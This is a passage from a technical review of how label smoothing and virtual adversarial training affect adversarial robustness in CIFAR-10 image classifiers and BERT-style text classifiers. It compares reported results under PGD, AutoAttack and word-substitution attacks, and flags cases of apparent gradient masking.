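Labels that reflect similarities between classes have worked better. Wei and colleagues cite a result in which distillation from a teacher network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 41% to 48%. They use features shared by several classes to explain both robust overfitting and the benefit of soft labels.

Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck", so in a picture of a car they raise the logits of the right class and a wrong one. This helps early in training, because wheels rule out cats, frogs and most other classes. Later, the remaining loss comes largely from the raised "truck" logit, which an attacker can exploit. Training with a one-hot label then makes the network rely less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. This lowers the loss on the training images, but the network loses evidence that would have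 helped it with new ones. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability reduces the incentive to drop the shared feature.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues multiplied each feature entering the network's last layer by its weight for each class, and averaged the results over adversarially altered test images. They then compared these averages between classes and added up the positive similarities. The total was 16.7 after ten passes, 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. With distillation it hardly fell after the peak. The same pattern appeared on two other datasets, under an L2 budget and in a vision transformer.

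The measurements show only a correlation, since nobody forced a network to keep its shared features and checked whether robust overfitting disappeared. They are also more relevant to distillation than to ordinary label smoothing, because ordinary label smoothing gives "truck" no more probability than "frog" on a picture of a car.

Wei and colleagues prove that, in a three-class model with a linear classifier, adversarial training gives the shared features a weight of zero above a certain attack budget, and that label smoothing raises this threshold. But the smoothed loss in their proof contains a term that directly rewards larger logits for the wrong classes. Only the shared features can raise those logits in this model, so the conclusion follows almost automatically from the choice of loss.

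### Smoothing hard examples more

Lee and colleagues trace the problem to particular images. They count how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image over the course of training, and call the images with the most mistakes hard. Several experiments suggest that adversarial training can only memorise them:

- When the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images were part of the training set, the network's robust accuracy on them reached up to 100%. When they were left out, it was 0%. Easy images that were left out still had substantial robust accuracy.
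- Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% of random guessing, compared with 39.56% for the 10,000 easiest. With ordinary training the two sets were almost equally useful.
- Assigning random labels to the 5,000 hardest images hardly changed robust accuracy.
- Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%.

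The timing also fits. Robust accuracy on test images started to fall just when the network began to fit the hard images.

Since removing images lowers ordinary accuracy, Lee and colleagues keep them and smooth their labels instead. They train normally for 90 passes while counting the mistakes on each image, and rescale the counts so that the easiest image scores 0 and the hardest 1. From then on, each image's smoothing is proportional to its score. If the hardest image's true class keeps a target of 0.8, an image with a score of 0.5 keeps 0.9 and the easiest keeps 1. For ten classes, these targets correspond to α ≈ 0.22, 0.11 and 0.

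This raised robust accuracy in all eight comparisons in the table, usually by one to two points, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 0.8 points. The uniform version used the same average amount of smoothing, so the benefit comes from how the smoothing is distributed across images. Smoothing only the easy images made the network less robust. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that soft labels help by preserving shared features on every image, although a teacher's more informative labels might still help in that way.

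The gain shrinks when other improvements are already in place. Added to robust self-training, smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%.

The SVHN results also show that softened labels can make PGD overstate robustness even when the network has trained on adversarial examples. With PGD-based training, smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger attack. Part of the improvement is real, but the gap between the two attacks grew from 18 points without smoothing to 28 with uniform smoothing and 35 with smoothing by difficulty.

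### Soft labels with one-step training

Combining soft labels with an attack that needs little compute is tempting, because the search for adversarial examples takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. The combination sometimes improves robustness and sometimes only appears to.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* reports an illusory gain in robustness from label smoothing. To expose the problem, it uses a training method that adds a large random step to each image, takes one FGSM step and clips the result back to the budget of 8/255. Without label smoothing, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With label smoothing at α ≈ 0.83 and random steps of up to six times the budget, accuracy under the same attack was about 75%.

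The random step explains why the network learns so little from this training. If the FGSM step is as long as the budget, then for two thirds of the input values the random step is so large that FGSM can't change their value after clipping. The network therefore trains mostly on random noise at the edge of the budget. Changing the labels is unlikely to make this training provide real protection, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* attributes the 75% to gradient masking. Most of the masking disappeared with ten attack steps instead of one.

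Soft labels did better in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025). A sparse attack can change a few pixels by any amount, here 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. One-step training against it suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. The test combined several white-box and black-box sparse attacks.

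| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.0% |
| One step, with soft labels | 29.3% |
| One step, full method | 63.0% |
| 20 steps, TRADES loss | 61.7% |
| 20 steps, TRADES loss with the same additions | 65.5% |

The soft labels are a running average of the network's past predictions, so they vary between images, unlike those of ordinary label smoothing. The full method adds the TRADES loss and random noise on the training images. It took 50 minutes to train, compared with over five hours for the 20-step versions.

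Zhong and colleagues attribute the benefit to a different kind of smoothness from the one VAT aims at. They look at how sharply the training loss can change when the network's weights change slightly. Their upper limit on this change adds up the label shares of the classes whose predicted probability rises. A one-hot label gives one class the whole share, so the sum is one whenever that class's probability rises. A soft label gives every class some share, and the probabilities can't all rise at once because they add up to one. The sum therefore stays below one, which lowers the limit and makes training more stable. This matters more for sparse attacks, where a tiny change in the weights can switch the attack to entirely different pixels.

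The two studies used different budgets, labels and attacks, so they don't contradict each other. The second gives much stronger evidence of real protection because its test included attacks that need no gradients.

### The best results under AutoAttack

The gains in robust accuracy below are all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they come from different networks and attacks, so only large differences between them mean much. Weight averaging means testing the network with a running average of the weights it had during training.

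| Change | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label smoothing | 0.2 | Lee and colleagues |
| TRADES instead of adversarial training | 1.1 | Gowal and colleagues |
| Weight averaging | 1.4 | Gowal and colleagues |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 2.2 | Lee and colleagues |
| VAT-like penalty on 500,000 unlabelled images | 2.4 | Carmon and colleagues |
| A much larger network | 3.1 | Gowal and colleagues |
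| Fixed pseudo-labels on 500,000 unlabelled images | 7.6 | Gowal and colleagues |

Someone with access to more images should therefore start there, and treat smoothing by difficulty as a possible refinement.

Carmon and colleagues' self-trained network had 62.5% accuracy under their own PGD attack and 59.53% under AutoAttack. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues raised the record to 65.88% by combining TRADES, pseudo-labels, weight averaging, a different activation function and a network with 267 million weights. Without additional images, the same method reached 57.20%. Under an L2 budget of 128/255, it reached 80.53% with the additional images and 74.50% without them.

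Later models have broken those records. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's 2026 table scores 75.28%, more than nine points above the 2020 record for the same L∞ budget.

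## Applying the two methods to text

Label smoothing works on a text classifier without modification, because it changes only the training target. VAT needs an input that it can change by a tiny amount. Words can't be changed this way, but a text classifier converts each word into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers that it learns during training. These numbers can take any value, so VAT can perturb them instead.

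An attacker who submits a film review can change the embeddings only by changing the text. They can swap a word for a synonym, misspell it or add a sentence, and the network then looks up different embeddings. VAT on embeddings therefore trains the network on inputs that no text can produce, and it is an open question whether this helps with the inputs an attacker can produce.

### Virtual adversarial training on word embeddings

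Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, joined the word embeddings of a document into one long vector and applied VAT to it. They found the perturbation with a single power iteration and limited the L2 norm of the whole perturbation to ε. As with images, unlabelled documents can contribute to training.

Training could escape the penalty by making every embedding a hundred times longer, since a perturbation of fixed length would then hardly matter. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embedding v of each word:

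normalised v = (v − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation apply to each coordinate separately, and frequent words count for more in both.

The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, and it was first trained to predict the next word. The table gives its test errors in per cent. IMDB consists of film reviews, Elec of electronics reviews, RCV1 of news articles, DBpedia of Wikipedia pages and Rotten Tomatoes of snippets from film reviews.

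| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 0.90 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial training, using labels | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 0.79 | 16.8 |
| VAT | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 0.76 | 19.1 |
| Both | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | – | 16.6 |

On IMDB, VAT removed a fifth of the errors. Random perturbations of labelled and unlabelled reviews reduced the error only to 6.78%.

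VAT made the Rotten Tomatoes classifier worse. That dataset has about 9,600 labelled snippets, averaging 20 words, and Miyato and colleagues added 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. In each training step, they used 64 texts for the labelled loss and 512 for the VAT penalty. They suspect that the penalty outweighed the labelled loss, making the network's predictions more consistent but less accurate. Adding the label-based adversarial loss solved the problem.

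These experiments included no attacks. Miyato and colleagues wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

### How far a word swap moves the input

The IMDB settings allow a rough comparison of the sizes of embedding changes and word changes. Each embedding had 256 coordinates, normalised to a variance of 1, so a typical embedding has length √256 = 16. After adversarial training or VAT, the 15 nearest neighbours of "great" lay at cosine distances of 0.159 to 0.331. Two vectors of length 16 at cosine distance c are 16√(2c) apart, so these neighbours would be about 9 to 13 away from "great".

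An ε of 5 worked very well on IMDB, but it limits the perturbation to a whole review, which averages 239 words. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size moves each word by only 0.32. Even if VAT applied all of it to "great", the embedding would move little more than halfway to the nearest other word. An attacker who replaces ten words, each with a neighbour 9 away, moves the input by 9√10 ≈ 28. This estimate assumes embeddings of length 16, and individual ones can be longer or shorter, but it suggests that the region VAT smooths around a review contains no other review.

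The logit gap shows what would have to happen for the protection to extend further. If the logits are roughly linear in the embeddings, swapping one word changes the gap by

(new embedding − old embedding) · g

where g is the difference between the two logits' gradients with respect to that word's embedding. VAT tends to make g small near the original text. A swap is harmless only if g stays small all the way to the new word, and nothing in the training enforces that.

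VAT also moves the word embeddings themselves, which may help more. "Bad" was originally the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two fit into the same sentences, but it dropped to 21st after VAT. The neighbours of "great" moved closer, from distances of 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331. When words with the same sentiment are close together, an attacker has more trouble finding a synonym that the classifier treats differently. This benefit may not extend to misspellings, because a network that splits unfamiliar words into fragments will split "fo01ish" into several pieces, whose embeddings need not be near that of "foolish".

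### Smoothness penalties for language models

Many later text classifiers start from a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand examples can easily overfit, and Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used a penalty closely related to VAT's to prevent this. For each text, SMART looks for the embedding change r that maximises

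KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) + KL(p(x + r) ‖ p(x))

with no coordinate changing by more than ε. VAT uses only the first term and limits the L2 length.

The second term matters when a confident prediction becomes much less confident. If the probability of one of two classes falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the first term is 0.64 and the second is 1.61. When the prediction changes very little, the two terms are almost equal, so adding the second has nearly the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight. SMART makes very small changes to the input, with ε = 0.00001 and a single gradient step, so the symmetric form probably makes little difference.

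SMART also has a second component, which discourages the outputs from moving far from those of a running average of earlier weights.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced ALUM in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. The method applies a VAT penalty during pre-training, before the model learns any particular task. They argue that VAT suits this stage better than label-based adversarial training because a missing word often has several acceptable substitutes, so the "true" label is unreliable. They trained a BERT model normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000. Each step with the penalty took about one and a half times as long as a normal step.

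### Accuracy on unaltered text

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The task in MNLI and RTE is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive. MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE only 2,500. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on far more text, and the version used here is also larger. The figures are percentage accuracies on the development sets.

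| Model and fine-tuning | MNLI | RTE | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 92.9 |
| BERT, smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 92.9 |
| BERT, running-average term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 92.8 |
| BERT, SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 93.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 90.2 | 86.6 | 96.4 |
| RoBERTa, SMART | 91.1 | 92.0 | 96.9 |

The gain is largest on RTE, where the risk of overfitting is greatest. Either component alone provides nearly all of that gain, so smoothness is not the only way to get it. On MNLI, most of the gain comes from the smoothness penalty.

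The ALUM study has a better control than most of these studies. The control is a BERT model trained without the penalty for 1.6 million steps, which matches ALUM's extra computing time. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The standard model scored 88.5, the control 89.6 and ALUM 90.8. On MNLI, the three scored 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8%.

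Virtual adversarial perturbations can also help decide which texts to label. *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computes a perturbation for BERT's summary vector of each unlabelled sentence, groups similar perturbations and labels one sentence from each group. This matched or beat other selection methods on four datasets. The experiments measured only F1 and included no attacks.

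### Adversarial benchmarks

An adversarial benchmark is a fixed collection of difficult texts. It resembles a transfer attack, since nobody wrote the texts to fool the specific network being tested.

For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs that fooled earlier models. SMART raised RoBERTa's test accuracy on these pairs from 49.7% to 57.1%, and ALUM raised it to 57.0%. (The SMART paper's table lists 53.7% as ordinary RoBERTa's test accuracy, but that is its development score.) On a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage, the longer-trained BERT had an F1 score of 56.2 and ALUM 60.4. ALUM gained 4.2 points there but only 1.2 on unaltered SQuAD, so it narrowed the gap between scores on the two versions.

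The ANLI result is weaker evidence than it appears, because these networks had trained on ANLI's training examples. A higher score may only mean that they learned a hard dataset better.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a test without this problem. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, contains altered texts from five GLUE tasks, and the networks trained only on the ordinary versions. Wang and colleagues generated most of the texts by attacking BERT and RoBERTa, then kept those that fooled several models and to which human annotators still gave the original label. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy on some kinds of change.

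| Change to the text | Ordinary | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes from a lexical database | 49.81 | 62.65 |
| Synonyms with similar embeddings | 56.54 | 62.93 |
| Substitutes that BERT suggests from context | 60.47 | 65.09 |
| Typos | 57.19 | 58.03 |
| Irrelevant text added | 41.89 | 40.13 |
| Sentence pairs from ANLI | 16.58 | 15.54 |

SMART helped by 5 to 13 points on word substitutions but hardly at all on typos. It did slightly worse on added text and on ANLI pairs. These results are roughly what one would expect if smoothness in embedding space extends to words with similar meanings but not much further. They also support the suspicion that SMART's gain on ANLI itself came from ANLI's training data.

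SMART raised RoBERTa's average score over the five tasks from 50.21% to 53.71%. But BERT with SMART scored 30.29%, below the 33.68% of a large BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning. Even the gain for RoBERTa may overstate SMART's benefit, because Wang and colleagues selected texts that fool ordinarily trained BERT and RoBERTa models, which puts the ordinary versions at a disadvantage.

Large reported gains also need independent checking. *InfoBERT* (2020) reports that FreeLB, a form of label-based adversarial training on embeddings, makes models much more robust. But on AdvGLUE, RoBERTa with FreeLB scored 50.47%, about the same as without it.

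### Word-substitution attacks on the trained network

A stronger test is to attack each network directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, did this for ten published defences on BERT and an improved one of their own. Their attacks use the network's output scores to find the words that most affect the prediction and replace them one at a time. TextFooler picks synonyms from a list of similar words, and BERT-Attack picks words that BERT rates as likely in context. The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in each item from AG News, a set of news items in four categories, and 10% in each IMDB review.

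One of the defences was TA-VAT, which comes from *TAVAT* (2020) and adjusts the embedding perturbation word by word. Li and colleagues class it with FreeLB as adversarial training, and their general formula for that group uses the true label. TA-VAT's results are therefore evidence about training on embedding perturbations in general, and only indirectly about VAT's penalty. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

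| Training | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| Training on altered texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |

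Smoothness in embedding space carries over only partly to word changes. TA-VAT raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12 points on AG News and 18 on IMDB, without lowering accuracy on unaltered text, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts the network had classified correctly. Training on texts altered by an attack worked better than TA-VAT against TextFooler on AG News but worse on IMDB, where the reviews are longer and allow many more combinations of word swaps. This training also requires the defender to know the attack in advance.

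FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB, which takes more steps and removes the limit on the perturbation's length. With PGD on the embeddings, raising this limit, ε, from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 21.8% to 45.2%, while accuracy on unaltered text stayed at about 95%. This fits the estimate that small perturbations fall far short of the nearest other word. For FreeLB, the same increase in ε raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% but did not improve it under BERT-Attack.

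SMART's limit is much smaller still. For a 44-word news item and embeddings with 768 coordinates, a change of 0.00001 to every coordinate has a total length of about 0.002. Someone who wants SMART to protect against word swaps should probably try a much larger ε first.

Published settings for FreeLB also differ. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), which still uses FreeLB as a baseline, lists values of ε from 0.15 to 0.6 and attributes them to the original FreeLB paper. Li and colleagues cite the original paper for a typical value of 0.01. A FreeLB result is hard to interpret unless the study states the value of ε.

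Accuracy under an image attack that stays within the budget can only overestimate robustness, but accuracy under a text attack can also underestimate it, because a swap may change the meaning and therefore the correct answer. Wang and colleagues discarded about 90% of the texts their attacks generated. Most of these failed automatic checks, such as whether they fooled other models, but human annotators also rejected more than half of those that passed.

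### Label smoothing against word substitution

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, used smoothed labels to fine-tune BERT, a smaller version called distilBERT, and a related model called ALBERT. Their main experiments use α = 0.45. This is strong smoothing, because with two classes it gives an optimal logit gap of 1.24, about the same as α = 0.8 with ten classes.

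They attacked BERT in four ways. TextFooler and BAE, which chooses substitutes much as BERT-Attack does, use only the network's outputs. SemAttack and a method that Yang and colleagues call the gradient-based attack also use its gradients. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified texts on which each attack succeeded, first without smoothing and then with it. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and SNLI is a task like MNLI.

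| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.38 → 88.92 | 88.26 → 77.47 | 99.32 → 92.90 | 96.50 → 96.15 |
| BAE | 57.11 → 53.42 | 74.83 → 62.82 | 55.35 → 45.14 | 74.95 → 74.82 |
| SemAttack | 86.41 → 54.05 | 52.65 → 30.49 | 93.55 → 36.17 | 99.11 → 91.94 |
| Gradient-based attack | 98.38 → 82.94 | 98.63 → 68.88 | 99.90 → 87.02 | 96.10 → 86.36 |

Label smoothing lowered every attack success rate in the table and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered text. But most TextFooler attacks on the smoothed networks still succeeded. Their success rates imply an accuracy under attack of about 21% on AG News, 10% on SST-2, 7% on Yelp and 3% on SNLI.

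Yang and colleagues present it as a strength that smoothing helps much more against attacks that use gradients, but this pattern resembles a warning sign of gradient masking. SemAttack, the gradient-based attack, succeeded more often than TextFooler on three of the four datasets without smoothing, but less often on all four with it. On Yelp, smoothing cut SemAttack's success rate to 36.17%, although TextFooler could still fool the network on 92.90% of the texts. The attacks allow different substitutions, so they need not rank in any particular order, but a ranking that reverses when the labels are smoothed suggests that the gradient attacks have stopped working properly.

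The size of the logits may be the cause. SemAttack follows Carlini and Wagner in balancing two aims: changing the prediction and keeping the alteration small. Smoothing shrinks the logits, which can reduce the weight of the first aim relative to the second unless the attacker adjusts the balance. Yang and colleagues report no such adjustment and no other attack adapted to smoothing. They ran TextFooler and BAE at their default settings, except for a looser similarity requirement for BAE on AG News.

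The smaller gains against TextFooler and BAE are more believable. With two classes, dividing all the logits by a constant does not change which swap lowers the true class's probability most, so smaller logits alone would hardly affect these attacks. Output-based attacks can still fail when the scores are too extreme to guide their swaps. One defence that Li and colleagues tested combines predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the logits and 78.6% when it took a vote, because the votes were nearly unanimous. Label smoothing makes the scores less extreme, so this problem is unlikely to explain its gains.

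Those gains are also uneven. With ALBERT, smoothing reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 77.66% to 56.72% but raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60.15% to 65.02%. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on one set of film reviews and tested it on another, TextFooler succeeded about 91% of the time with or without smoothing. On AG News, α = 0.1 already reduced TextFooler's success rate to 78.39%, and the stronger smoothing barely lowered it further.

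Label smoothing also made BERT less confident in its mistakes. On SST-2, its average confidence on texts that TextFooler had successfully altered fell from 78% to 64%. Much of this drop follows from the training target, which gives the true class a probability of only 0.775 when there are two classes.

A fairer test would scale up the smoothed network's logits to match the ordinary network's before running the gradient attacks, and would retune the balance in SemAttack. It would count a text as correctly classified only if all four attacks failed on it. Human annotators would check that the successful changes preserved the meaning.
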